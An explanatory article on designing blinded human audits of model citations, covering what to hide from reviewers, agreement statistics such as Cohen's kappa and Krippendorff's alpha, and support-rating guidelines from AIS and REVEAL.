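# Blinded Human Audits of Model-Generated Evidence: Protocol Design, Inter-Rater Agreement and Unclear Ratings

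## What a blinded evidence audit checks and how agreement is measured

Language models that answer questions from documents often cite a passage as evidence for each claim. In a blinded evidence audit, people check these citations. A *reviewer* reads one claim, or one intermediate statement from the model's chain of reasoning (a *reasoning step*), beside the exact passage the model cited for it (the *cited span*). The reviewer then decides whether the span *supports* the claim or step, meaning that the span is enough to establish it. The audit is blinded because its organisers withhold information that could sway the decision, such as which model wrote the step.

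Other models already do most of this checking because they are fast and cheap. Human audits are small by comparison and are mainly used to test whether the automatic checking works well. Because that test depends on a few human ratings, auditors also measure how far the reviewers agree. The statistics for this come mostly from content analysis, the branch of communication research in which trained readers sort newspaper articles or speeches into categories.

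### One item and what stays hidden

In an invented example, a model is answering the question "Which country did the discoverer of penicillin come from?" One of its steps is "Alexander Fleming came from Scotland," for which it cites this sentence from an encyclopedia article: "Fleming returned from holiday in September 1928 and found that a mould had killed the bacteria on one of his plates."

A reviewer gives one rating to each *item*, which consists of a step, its span, and the question for context. The reviewer has written instructions and can rate the item "supported", "unsupported" or, if they cannot decide, "unclear". The right rating here is "unsupported", because the sentence about the mould contains no information about where Fleming came from. The *audit packet* consists of all the items and any surrounding text the organisers allow.

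The organisers do not tell the reviewer which model wrote the step or what scores it received. They also withhold the verdict of a *model judge* (a language model that rates outputs in place of a human), the *gold label* (the reference answer against which a benchmark scores outputs) and any ratings from other reviewers.

Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, studied question-answering systems in which one model writes a rationale and another verifies it. Their blind reviewer saw the question, evidence passages, answer and rationale, but not the verifying model's support label, confidence or note, the experimental condition, or the group from which the item was drawn. They said they hid these fields to avoid anchoring, in which a number or verdict that a reviewer has already seen influences the reviewer's own judgement. They did not measure how much influence each hidden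 field would have had, so the case for hiding some of them rests mostly on common sense.

A reviewer who sees the model's name and thinks highly of the model may read a loose citation generously. One who sees "confidence 0.97" may look for a reading of the mould sentence that would justify the score. Seeing the gold answer makes it harder to rate a correct step as unsupported. In the Fleming item, for example, the gold answer is "Scotland" and the step matches it. Some benchmarks also have gold labels for support itself. If reviewers see these labels, they can copy them, and the audit will then miss any mistakes in the benchmark.

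There is some direct evidence on how seeing a model judge's verdict affects raters. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) showed experts the judge's answer and reasons when their ratings differed from the judge's. The experts could keep their own rating, switch, or accept the judge's answer as a viable alternative. They kept their own only 15–17% of the time. Experts working on questions near their field switched significantly more often than experts who had written the questions themselves, who tended to call the difference subjective. The task was spotting irrelevant paragraphs, so the percentages don't carry over to support ratings. Some of the switches were presumably honest corrections, but an audit meant to test the judge can't distinguish corrections from deference. The simplest remedy is to hide the verdict until the rater has submitted a rating.

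Hiding reviewers' ratings from one another also serves a statistical purpose. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-analysis program, the communication scholar Krippendorff lists practices that make agreement look better than it is: choosing reviewers who know each other well, letting them discuss how to read the instructions, and settling doubts by consensus. High agreement after a discussion may only mean that the most confident person persuaded the others. It doesn't show whether a different group with the same instructions would have produced the same ratings. *Adjudication*, in which a further reviewer usually settles the disagreements, therefore comes after everyone has rated alone, and the agreement figure has to come from the ratings made before it.

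Removing these fields doesn't guarantee ignorance, since a model's style of writing can give it away.

### Support, truth and reliance

Reviewers in an evidence audit judge only whether the cited span supports the step, not whether the step is true or whether the model relied on the span when writing it. The Fleming step is true, since Fleming was a Scot, but the cited span doesn't support it. Reviewers can't tell from the item whether the model relied on the span.

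A step can also be supported but false. Suppose a web page wrongly gives Fleming's home country as Ireland, and the model writes "Fleming came from Ireland" and cites that page. The span supports the step, so the correct rating is "supported", even though the step is false. Reviewers find this uncomfortable, but they can judge support from the text on the screen, while judging truth takes outside research or prior knowledge, and reviewers differ in what they know. If truth affected the ratings, the audit would partly measure what each reviewer remembered about Fleming.

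It is even harder to establish whether the model relied on the passage. Fleming's biography almost certainly appeared many times in its training data, so the model could have written the step from memory and then attached the nearest sentence with his name in it. That could have happened even if the sentence had been a perfect match. Testing for reliance requires changing or removing the passage, running the model again and checking whether the step changes. Zhang and Wu run this type of experiment at a later point in the process. They hold the evidence and the answer fixed, alter only the rationale sent to the verifying model, and record whether its output changes. They treat the rationale as a message from one model to another, and explicitly not as "a hidden trace of the model's thinking". A support rating calls for the same caution because it describes only a relation between two pieces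 of text.

Zhang and Wu's experiments also show that a single rating can mix up the answers to two questions. The verifying model originally returned one "supported" field. On 100 questions from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that each need facts from more than one article, they replaced that field with separate ones for the answer, the rationale and the output as a whole. When they swapped a wrong name, date or place into the rationale, the model marked the answer as supported in 90% of cases and the rationale as faithful in 12%. The overall field was also at 12%, so it matched the rationale result. A reader who saw only the overall figure could easily have concluded that the answers were bad. A human reviewer given one vague question is also free to decide privately what it means.

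### Why people still do the rating

Researchers use human ratings to validate the model judges that check citations. Hwang and colleagues found 17 benchmarks for long, cited research reports and summarised 12 that validate their automatic scores against human ones. This comparison can also affect a benchmark's format. Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) chose pass/fail criteria over graded scales for *L2-Bench*, a test of how well models design language lessons, partly so that they could better calibrate human reviewers and the model judge.

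Hwang and colleagues examined a benchmark of computer-science questions in which a Gemini model judges citations on two measures. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim at least partly. When experts chose which claims to check, they agreed with the judge 50% to 63% of the time, partly because they and the judge were often rating different claims. When both rated the same claims, agreement rose to 69% for recall and 75% for precision. In the remaining disagreements, the judge was typically more lenient than the experts. Such leniency inflates the scores of the systems being rated, and it can't be detected from the judge's ratings alone.

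A second model judge would be a poor substitute for the experts. Hwang and colleagues ran the benchmark with six judges from three companies, and the judges' overall scores correlated strongly, at 0.73 to 0.92. These correlations indicate consistency, but they would be just as high if all six judges missed the same problems.

Human ratings also need checking, because a rating is a weak standard if another person would have given a different one. When these experts compared whole reports and said which they preferred, two of them gave the same verdict in only 55% of pairs. However, preference between long reports is much less clearly defined than whether evidence supports a claim, and ties made agreement harder to reach.

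### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two reviewers, A and B, each rate ten items and never use "unclear":

| | B: supported | B: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| A: supported | 6 | 1 |
| A: unsupported | 1 | 2 |

They agree on eight items out of ten. *Percent agreement* is that share, 80%.

Percent agreement includes agreement that would occur by chance. Artstein and Poesio, in their survey *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that two people who guess evenly between two labels will agree on half the items, and with three labels on a third. An agreement of 80% is therefore less impressive in an audit with two possible ratings than in one with three. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, add that 0% is not a meaningful reference point, because two people working independently would almost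 never disagree on every item. Without a meaningful zero, scores such as 60% or 80% are hard to interpret.

*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the free part. With $A_o$ for observed agreement and $A_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which is how often the reviewers would agree if each used the labels at their usual rates but assigned them without looking at the items. In the table, each reviewer rates seven items supported and three unsupported. By chance, they would agree on "supported" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 and on "unsupported" with probability 0.3 × 0.3, so $A_e$ = 0.58. The observed agreement is 0.80, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.52.

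If both split items instead go the same way, with A rating them "supported" and B rating them "unsupported", A has eight "supported" ratings and B has six. $A_e$ then falls to 0.56 and kappa rises to 0.55, even though the reviewers disagree as often as before and A is now consistently more lenient than B. Hayes and Krippendorff regard this as a serious defect, because a systematic difference between reviewers is evidence of unreliability.

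Artstein and Poesio are more forgiving. They compare the situation to consulting an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst, who agree less often but whose advice deserves more trust when they do. But they too recommend a coefficient that pools everybody's ratings into one distribution when the aim is to learn whether other reviewers with the same instructions would produce the same ratings, which is what matters in an audit. They also say the choice rarely makes much difference in practice, and in this example the difference is 0.03.

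Cohen's original kappa covers only two reviewers. When a paper reports a "kappa" for three or more, it is often Joseph Fleiss's coefficient, which pools the ratings and is closer to alpha than to Cohen's kappa.

### Krippendorff's alpha

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement observed within items and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance would produce. If reviewers never disagree, alpha is 1. If they disagree as much as chance would have them do, it is 0, and it can go below 0 if they manage to do worse. For *nominal* labels, meaning labels with no order among them, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives formulas that come to

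$$D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c \neq k} o_{ck} \qquad\qquad D_e = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{c \neq k} n_c\, n_k$$

Here $n$ is the number of ratings that share an item with at least one other rating, $n_c$ is the number of those with label $c$, and $o_{ck}$ counts how often label $c$ is paired with label $k$ within an item. Each pair is counted twice, once as $(c, k)$ and once as $(k, c)$.

$D_e$ is the probability that two ratings differ when they are drawn at random, without replacement, from the ratings pooled across all items. The formula uses $n-1$ because one fewer rating remains for the second draw.

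In the ten-item example the bag holds 20 ratings. Six items with two "supported" ratings give 12, and the two split items add one each, for 14 "supported" in all. The other 6 are "unsupported". Each split item counts once as supported–unsupported and once as unsupported–supported, which makes four mismatches. So

- $D_o$ = 4/20 = 0.2
- $D_e$ = 2 · 14 · 6 / (20 · 19) = 0.442
- $\alpha$ = 1 − 0.2/0.442 = 0.55

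The reviewers disagreed a little less than half as often as randomly drawn ratings would. Alpha stays at 0.55 regardless of which reviewer gave which rating on the two split items, because the formula uses only the pooled totals.

Krippendorff's own first example has the same totals, two reviewers and ten items with 14 ratings of one kind and 6 of the other, but the reviewers disagree on four items instead of two. Percent agreement is 60% instead of 80%. Alpha is only 0.095, because pairing those ratings at random would give about 56% agreement. Alpha depends heavily on these totals, and when one label is rare, it can be low even though the reviewers agree on nearly everything.

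Audits seldom produce a complete set of ratings, because reviewers drop out or the organisers give each person only part of the packet. Alpha can still be calculated from whatever ratings each item has. An item with two ratings yields two ordered pairs and one with three yields six, so the calculation divides each item's pair counts by one less than its number of ratings to make every rating count once. It leaves out items with a single rating, since they yield no pairs.

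Suppose a third reviewer joins the example and has time to rate only four items. She calls the two split items unsupported and agrees with A and B on two of the six they both called supported. There are now 24 ratings, 16 "supported" and 8 "unsupported". On each split item, four of the six ordered pairs mismatch, and dividing by two gives 2 per item, or 4 in total. $D_o$ is 4/24, or 0.167, $D_e$ is 2 · 16 · 8/(24 · 23), or 0.464, and alpha is 0.64. The six items she didn't rate stay in the calculation. An "unclear" rating differs from a blank because the reviewer looked at the item and recorded a judgement.

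Alpha can also give some disagreements more weight than others. If the labels are "fully supported", "partly supported" and "unsupported", an *ordinal* version of the formula gives less weight to a disagreement between adjacent labels than to one between the extremes. The choice of version can change the result considerably. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people judged, on a four-point scale, how newspaper articles portrayed a political candidate's chances. The ordinal alpha is 0.76, but it falls to 0.48 if the four points are treated as unordered labels. An alpha value is therefore hard to interpret unless the version is named.

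### What counts as high enough

By convention, an alpha of 0.80 or more counts as reliable, and a value between 0.667 and 0.80 supports only tentative conclusions. Both thresholds come from Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis. Reidsma and Carletta explain the reasoning behind the upper one in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*. Content analysts typically rated texts to look for correlations between two variables, and Krippendorff observed that such correlations "tend to be insignificant" when the ratings had a reliability below 0.8. Noise in the ratings had hidden the relationship. The 0.80 threshold therefore began as an observation about one field's data, and no derivation shows that it is the right threshold for a citation audit.

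The lower threshold had even less justification. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff first offered it in "highly tentative and cautious" terms, and later treated 0.80 as the minimum for any serious purpose, calling even that "a pretty low standard". Medical researchers often use a more lenient scale by Landis and Koch, which labels agreement from 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate". The ten-item audit's agreement of 0.55 is moderate on that scale but below both of Krippendorff's thresholds.

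Some papers report instead that agreement was significantly better than chance. Hayes and Krippendorff call that test irrelevant. People who read the same sentence with the same instructions will nearly always agree more often than chance would predict. Users of the ratings need to know how far the raters fall short of perfect agreement and whether that shortfall is tolerable.

That requires an interval around alpha, which Hayes and Krippendorff compute by bootstrapping. They redraw the pairs of ratings at random thousands of times and recompute alpha each time. For the newspaper data, which has 159 ratings of 40 articles, alpha is 0.76 with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The estimated probability that the true value is below 0.80 is 95%, and the estimated probability that it is below 0.70 is about 1%.

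With only ten items, the interval for alpha would be too wide to be of much use. Changing a single rating could also move alpha considerably. If A and B had agreed that one of their two split items was supported, alpha would have been 0.75, which is nearly respectable. If they had split on one more of the six, it would have been 0.37, which is poor.

Krippendorff's argument for 0.80 also assumed that the disagreement was random noise. Reidsma and Carletta tested what happens when it isn't by simulating 3,000 examples with known true labels, corrupting the labels as a human reviewer might, and training a neural network on the result. When the errors were random, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, so the usual test against corrupted labels understated its accuracy. When the simulated reviewer overused one label, the network learnt to overuse it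 too, and its measured accuracy came out too high because the test labels contained the same bias. This could happen even at a kappa above 0.8 when the underlying relationship was weak.

That work was about training data, but the concern applies fairly directly to validating a model judge. If the reviewers tend to rate a step "supported" whenever it sounds familiar, and the judge has the same tendency, the two will agree often and the judge will look better than it is.

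### Agreeing and both being wrong

Everything so far concerns *reliability*, which is whether different reviewers produce the same ratings. *Validity* is whether the ratings are right. Low reliability is evidence against validity, because when two reviewers disagree about an item, at least one of them is mistaken or the instructions don't fit the item. High reliability is much weaker evidence for validity. Artstein and Poesio point out that two witnesses to an event can share a prejudice and both be objectively wrong.

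The Fleming item shows how easily this could happen. Two reviewers who already know that he was Scottish might glance at the span, see his name, and press "supported". The item would count as perfect agreement, and neither $D_o$ nor $D_e$ would show that the reviewers had relied on what they already knew.

Krippendorff makes the same distinction between replicability, which agreement among independent reviewers can establish, and accuracy, which means correspondence with a trusted standard. Accuracy is the stronger property, but such standards rarely exist, and an audit that had one for every item would not need reviewers. He does allow for testing small subsamples against a standard. An evidence audit could do this by planting a few items whose answers are beyond dispute, including the mould sentence, and counting how many reviewers get them wrong.

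Artstein and Poesio advise using more than two reviewers, partly because a larger group is less likely to misread the guidelines in the same way. Extra reviewers won't help if the guidelines don't include an instruction to set aside what they already know about Fleming.

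## Attributable to Identified Sources: wording the question reviewers answer

Besides being told to set aside outside knowledge, reviewers need to know what counts as support. Most support instructions in use today are variations on a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, nearly all of them at Google, first described it in a 2021 preprint. The journal version, *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2023), includes the full text of the instructions they gave to reviewers.

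### The "according to" test

Under AIS, a source supports a statement if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to the source, [statement]." In the penicillin example, the reader judges the sentence "According to this passage, Alexander Fleming came from Scotland." Even a reader who knows that Fleming was a Scot should reject it.

The full definition also covers statements that make sense only in context. It sets four conditions for a statement $s$ in a context $c$, which consists of the preceding text and the time of reading:

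1. The system supplies the statement together with $P$, the parts of a source that it cites.
2. A reader can tell what $s$ means in $c$.
3. A standalone declarative sentence $e$ can express that meaning.
4. A "generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to $P$, $e$."

The standalone sentence $e$ is the statement's *explicature*. Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". The explicature names Harrison and the album, and reviewers compare that sentence with the source. AIS doesn't apply to questions or commands, because their explicatures are still questions or commands.

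The generic hearer is an idealisation, and real reviewers differ in what they know and how strictly they apply the test. The source in the Harrison example gives his birth date (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) but not his age. Rashkin and colleagues still count the statement as attributable, because a reader can do the subtraction. In a harder example of theirs, a source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement gives the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that those three films make up the trilogy.

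Nobody can follow "use no outside knowledge" exactly, so the instructions have to name the inferences that reviewers may make. Rashkin and colleagues found they needed rules for names, such as whether a surname alone is enough to identify a person. They regard some use of personal knowledge as unavoidable and as a source of noise in the ratings.

### Asking first whether the statement makes sense

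AIS reviewers answer up to two questions about each item. They first see the model's output and any preceding conversation, with the source hidden, and say whether they can understand all of it. If they can't, their review of the item ends. If they can, the interface reveals the source and they say whether it fully supports everything in the output.

The intelligibility question keeps disagreements about what a step means out of the support ratings. For example, a step might read "He was born there in 1881," with nothing before it to identify the person or the place, and cite a span about Fleming's birth in Ayrshire in 1881. A helpful reviewer fills in "he" and "there" from the span and rates the step supported. A stricter one objects that the step could be about anybody and rates it unsupported. Both understand the span in the same way, but without the intelligibility question, their disagreement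 about the step would be recorded as one about evidence. Rashkin and colleagues point out that people naturally cooperate with a speaker and repair vague statements, especially when they can see the missing context. In their experience, hiding the source was crucial for keeping reviewers strict.

The filter also changes the denominator of AIS support scores, which cover only the outputs that passed it. Rashkin and colleagues tested a small language model on QReCC, a set of conversations in which users ask a series of questions. Before the model was trained on the task, reviewers understood 43.0% of its answers and found 82.6% of those supported. After training, the figures were 99.0% and 87.9%. Multiplying each pair of published percentages shows that about 36% of all answers passed both questions before training and 87% after, although the support scores differ by only about five points.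 An audit that filters items this way should report both the share that passed the filter and the support score.

There is less evidence that the filter improves the support ratings themselves. Rashkin and colleagues gave 200 news summaries to new, untrained reviewers and dropped the intelligibility question for one group. Two of the authors had already rated 50 of these summaries as experts. In the published comparison, the majority rating matched the experts' rating on 27 of the 50 with the question and on 26 without it. The group without the question felt less sure that they had understood the instructions (3.9 out of 5, against 4.5), and a few people reported that incoherent summaries slowed them down. But each group had only five to ten people.

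News summaries may have been a poor test of the question, because reviewers in the main study understood 90% of the models' summaries, which left little to filter out. The question is probably more useful when reviewers see items without their context, as often happens with single reasoning steps.

Another AIS rule doesn't transfer well to citation audits. Reviewers could flag an item as impossible to rate, and flagged ratings were left out of the scores. One example in their instructions of an item to flag is a passage that mentions "the event" at a development in the Bahamas without naming it. That was reasonable in a study where the researchers had supplied the passages. In a citation audit, the model chose the span. A span that doesn't identify its subject is one of the faults the audit is supposed to find, and flagging it would remove a bad citation from the count.

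### Training and agreement

Rashkin and colleagues tested the procedure on two sets of conversations, a set of news summaries and a set of one-sentence descriptions of tables, with 200 outputs from each model. Their nine reviewers were full-time paid staff in Hyderabad with no background in linguistics, and five of them rated each output. In training, reviewers first rated a pilot of 50 to 100 items and justified every rating in writing. The researchers used these justifications to find common errors and revise the instructions. They then inspected more ratings, settled the hard cases that reviewers had collected, and added the recurring ones to the guidelines.

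Reviewers also became faster. They averaged 375 seconds per conversational item in the pilot, when they had to write a justification as well, and 73 seconds by the end. News summaries still took 264 seconds each because the source was a whole article.

| Material | Intelligibility, alpha | Support, alpha | Support, pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.46 | 0.69 | 89% |
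| Answers in conversation (QReCC) | 0.91 | 0.76 | 89% |
| Replies in conversation (Wizard of Wikipedia) | 0.60 | 0.79 | 88% |
| Table descriptions (ToTTo) | 0.84 | 0.74 | 92% |

All four alphas for support fall between 0.667 and 0.80, a range that by convention allows only tentative conclusions, even though the reviewers had a pilot, revised instructions and practice on thousands of items. An alpha of 0.80 is therefore not a safe assumption when planning an audit by three colleagues in one afternoon.

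The reviewers agreed less with the experts than with one another. The two authors who served as experts rated 50 news summaries and 50 QReCC answers separately, then discussed them to reach a consensus. Against that consensus, the reviewers' alpha for support was 0.61 on the summaries and 0.54 on the answers. Their alpha for the intelligibility of the summaries was −0.04, about the level expected by chance.

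The experts tended to be harsher than the reviewers. In one case the answer credited John Mayer with creating a charity, but the matching sentence in the source said only "mayer". The reviewers accepted the match and the experts did not. Most of the disagreements about support in the conversational answers involved names like this. The nine reviewers had apparently settled on the same lenient reading, which measuring their agreement with one another could not detect.

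Reviewers also rated the reference answers that people had written for these datasets. In Wizard of Wikipedia, the source supported only 16% of the intelligible references, because the writers had been free to add their own opinions and experiences. The figure was 54% for the news summaries. These results are another reason to hide reference answers from reviewers.

### Partial support

The AIS instructions tell reviewers to mark a whole statement as not fully attributable if any part of it is missing from the source. In one example from the instructions, an answer dates the opening of the New York subway to "late 1904", but the source gives only the year, so the answer is not fully attributable.

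Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the same rule in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, a study of how long cited passages should be. They had models cite passages of 1 to 32 sentences and scored the citations with a model judge. To check the judge, they rated 200 statements themselves without knowing the dataset, the model or the passage-length setting. They labelled each cited passage relevant or irrelevant, then decided whether the passages together gave full support or none, counting partial support as none. The judge matched their support ratings on 82.5% of statements and their combined citation scores on 81.0%. These figures compare people with a model, so they don't show how often two people would agree.

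The usual alternative is a separate "partially supported" label. Shahabi, Roshandel and colleagues (2026), in *SimInter*, used one when they built simulated film viewers for testing recommendation systems. One model plays a viewer in an interview, and another extracts claims about the viewer's tastes and habits from the transcript. Three graduate students rated 105 of these claims against the transcripts, with four labels:

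- "Supported" meant that specific content in the interview directly justified the claim.
- "Partially supported" meant that the interview had relevant content but the claim was stronger or more specific.
- "Unsupported" meant that the interview had no relevant evidence.
- "Contradicted" meant that the interview conflicted with the claim.

Despite these definitions, one student chose "supported" and the other "partially supported" in 32% of pairs of ratings. Exact agreement on the four labels ranged from 46% to 70% across pairs of students. One student called 69% of the claims supported, another 42% and the third 25%. Shahabi and colleagues looked through the ratings and concluded that the strictest student had wanted nearly the same words in the interview, while the other two had accepted a paraphrase. The instructions didn't specify how much explicit evidence "supported" required, and the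 students had no practice round in which to discover that they differed.

When Shahabi and colleagues merged the four labels into two, counting "partially supported" as positive, agreement between pairs rose to 89–93%. Much of that agreement would have occurred by chance because the students rated nearly everything positive, and Cohen's kappa for the merged labels was only 0.11 to 0.37.

The improvement also depends on which category "partially supported" is merged with. Merging it with "supported" removes the boundary that the students disagreed about. Wang and colleagues' rule would merge it with "unsupported" instead, so those 32% of pairs would still disagree and agreement would be at most 68%, based on the published figure. The choice matters even more for the headline result. By majority vote, 94.3% of the claims were at least partially supported, but only 41.0% were fully supported.

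The strict merge is better for an evidence audit because a span that covers half of a step hasn't established the step. But a strict rule needs clear instructions. The AIS reviewers had a strict rule, worked examples and training, and they agreed on about 90% of pairs. Some of the difference from SimInter must come from the material, because a news summary is easier to check than a claim about someone's character. Even within SimInter, the students chose "supported" in 75% of ratings for what a viewer liked in films but in only 12% for the viewer's decision-making style.

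Reviewers can still record partial support if the analysis doesn't count it as support. In their experiment with untrained reviewers, Rashkin and colleagues also tried a five-point scale from "not at all" to "fully" attributable. The majority matched the experts on 31 of the 50 summaries when only the top score counted as support, 27 when the top two scores counted, and 27 with the plain yes/no question (again calculated from the published comparison). The gain over yes/no was not statistically significant. Reviewers liked the scale but spent longer on items they placed in the middle.

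### Whether each citation is needed

A model can pass a support test by citing many passages for every step, because one of them will often contain the evidence and a reviewer who considers them together has to answer "supported". Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, dealt with this by asking about support and necessity separately. Their models answered questions about videos and cited timed segments of the picture or sound. Given a single fact from an answer, reviewers first decided whether all the cited segments together established it. If so, they ticked only the segments required to prove it.

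Reviewers agreed on 86.1% of these attribution ratings, without a correction for chance, and on 73.7% of their answers to an earlier question about whether a fact could be checked against the video. Wan and colleagues attribute the lower figure mainly to one reviewer missing a subtle checkable claim that another had noticed, so they kept every fact that at least one reviewer had marked as checkable. This kept 216 facts, 15.2% of the data, that requiring consensus would have excluded. As with the intelligibility of news summaries in AIS, reviewers agreed less on which items to rate than on whether the evidence supported them.

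Asking reviewers whether a citation is "strictly required" causes a problem when citations overlap. If two encyclopedia entries each give Fleming's birthplace, either one would be enough, so neither is strictly required. A reviewer who takes the wording literally would tick neither, although both citations are good. Wang and colleagues asked whether each passage was relevant, which avoids this problem but gives credit to passages that only touch on the subject. A workable compromise is to ask whether a span establishes at least one part of the step. Both encyclopedia entries would then count, and a passage about Fleming's holiday would not.

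### Checking one link or two

Some systems put their own notes between the source and the final claim. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) trained a model to write peer reviews of scientific papers. The model keeps a log of claims, questions and observations as it reads a manuscript, and every strength or weakness in the review must cite entries in that log. A reader can therefore trace a criticism to a log entry, and from there to the manuscript.

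Two people audited 120 points of criticism or praise from the reviews of 30 papers. They checked whether the cited log entries supported each point and whether those entries were faithful to the manuscript. The entries supported 118 points (98.3%), but only 87.2% of the 172 entries were faithful, and 101 points (84.2%) passed both checks. The remaining 17 supported points relied on inaccurate entries. In some cases the model had read a number from the wrong row or column of a table, and in others it had added an explanation that the manuscript never gave.

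An audit of the first link alone would have reported a success rate of 98%. This is another "supported but false" case, but here the faulty source is the model's own notes. If a system cites its own summaries, extracted facts or memory, reviewers need to check those against the original document too, and the audit should report a separate rate for each link.

### A model instruction

The instruction "Use only the span" also needs a rule about the surrounding text. When Wang and colleagues rated their 200 statements, they often had to read beyond citations of one or two sentences to judge a claim, though this was their impression and they did not measure it. For example, a short span may begin with "He" when the name is in the previous sentence. The wording below lets reviewers use nearby text to identify people and things but not to supply missing facts. An audit of whether spans can stand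 alone should not allow reviewers to use nearby text at all. The wording also lets reviewers record partial support, which does not count as support. No study described here tested this exact combination of rules, so it needs a pilot.

> Before you see the cited span, read the question and the step. If you cannot tell what the step claims, choose "not understandable" and go to the next item. Otherwise, when the span appears, decide whether it would be accurate to write "According to this span" and then the step. Use only the span, not what you already know or could look up, and ignore whether the step is true or whether you trust the source. You may do simple arithmetic. You may also use any surrounding text on the page to find out who "he" is or what a shortened name refers to, but not to fill in a missing fact. Choose "supported" if the span covers every part of the step, including names,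 dates, amounts and words such as "first" or "only", even if it uses different words with the same meaning. If any part is missing or different, choose "unsupported", and also tick "partly covered" if the span covers some of the step. If you understand both texts and still cannot decide, choose "unclear" and write down why. If the step has several spans, rate them together, then tick each span that establishes at least one part of the step. For example, if the step is "Fleming, who was a Scot, returned from holiday in September 1928" and the span describes his return in September 1928 but does not mention his nationality, choose "unsupported" and tick "partly covered".

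## REVEAL and Sci-MMR: checking the evidence for each reasoning step

An instruction to compare a step with its cited span assumes that the step needs a span, and many steps in a chain of reasoning don't. Suppose someone asks a model whether Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin before he turned 50. The model answers "yes" after these three steps:

| Step | Cited span |
|---|---|
| 1. Fleming was born in August 1881. | "Alexander Fleming was born on 6 August 1881 in Ayrshire." |
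| 2. He discovered penicillin in September 1928. | "Fleming returned from holiday in September 1928 and found that a mould had killed the bacteria on one of his plates." |
| 3. So he was 47 when he discovered penicillin. | None |

In this invented example, both spans appear word for word in the source. Step 1 matches its span. Step 2 goes beyond its span, which mentions neither penicillin nor a discovery, though a reader who knows the story will probably fill in both without noticing. Step 3 cites nothing and doesn't need to, because it follows from the first two steps by subtraction.

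Rating step 3 "unsupported" because it lacks a citation would penalise the model for doing arithmetic. But rating it "supported" also seems wrong, because it relies on step 2, which has inadequate evidence.

### Separating facts from inferences

Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, set out rules for both problems. ("Chain of thought" is the usual name for a model's step-by-step answer.) Their dataset, REVEAL, contains answers that three language models wrote to questions from four existing collections, along with human ratings of every step. It was meant for testing automatic checkers. Each sentence of an answer counts as a step, and reviewers answered up to four questions about it:

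1. Is the step relevant to the question?
2. Does it bring in new information that needs a source (an *attribution step*), only draw an inference from the question or earlier steps (a *logic step*), or both?
3. If it brings in information, does a given passage support it fully, support it partially, contradict it or leave it unsupported?
4. If it draws an inference, is the inference correct?

When reviewers judge an inference, they assume that all the stated facts are true. In an example from the paper, a model gives the population of Texas as 39.53 million and California as 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The Texas figure is wrong, but the conclusion follows from the two numbers, so the inference counts as correct. By the same rule, step 3 of the Fleming chain is a correct logic step, and the error is in step 2.

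Jacovi and colleagues treat a faulty inference differently. Suppose step 3 had made a subtraction error and put Fleming's age at 57, and step 4 had concluded that he was over 50. Step 4 follows from step 3, but because step 3 is wrong, REVEAL leaves the logical correctness of step 4 undefined.

The rating was split into two tasks, which different people could do. One covered relevance, type and logic for the whole chain, and the other compared single steps with passages. Jacovi and colleagues argue that close reading of a passage and critical thinking about a whole argument interfere with each other. In their audit of answers about videos, Wan and colleagues instead had reviewers decide whether a fact needed checking and then check it immediately, while it was fresh in their minds. Neither group tested both approaches.

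The type label matters because REVEAL sends only attribution steps to the evidence check. If reviewers mistake a factual step for an inference, nobody compares it with a source. Sorting steps by type can be hard. For *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring how AI agents reason, three people sorted 120 steps into six types, including planning, reasoning and verification. Pairs agreed on 63.2% of steps on average, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.47. REVEAL's three types are probably easier to tell apart, but a cautious audit would still check the evidence for every step that at least one reviewer calls factual.

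REVEAL also differs from a citation audit because the models cited no evidence. Jacovi and colleagues retrieved up to three Wikipedia paragraphs for each factual step afterwards, so a rating of "unsupported" could mean that the search had failed. They examined 40 unsupported steps and found that 21 were factually correct. For 13 of those, the retrieved paragraph was relevant, but the reader needed further reasoning or background knowledge, such as what the letters "ACM" stand for.

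### Five reviewers and an alpha below 0.5

After three pilot rounds, Jacovi and colleagues collected five ratings per answer for each of the two tasks from a pool of 13 reviewers, and filled a few gaps themselves. Reviewers justified every rating in writing. Each step took 5 to 10 minutes. If that is the time for one reviewer, five ratings of all 4,207 steps would take roughly 1,750 to 3,500 hours, based on the published counts.

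Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for attribution and 0.46 for logic. Both are far below Krippendorff's lower threshold of 0.667 and below all four alphas that Rashkin and colleagues reported for a yes/no support question.

The wording of the labels explains some of this. "Partially" meant that the passage supported all the important information in the step but not all the information. "Unsupported" meant that some important information was missing from the passage. Reviewers therefore had to decide how important each missing detail was, which the instructions couldn't specify in advance.

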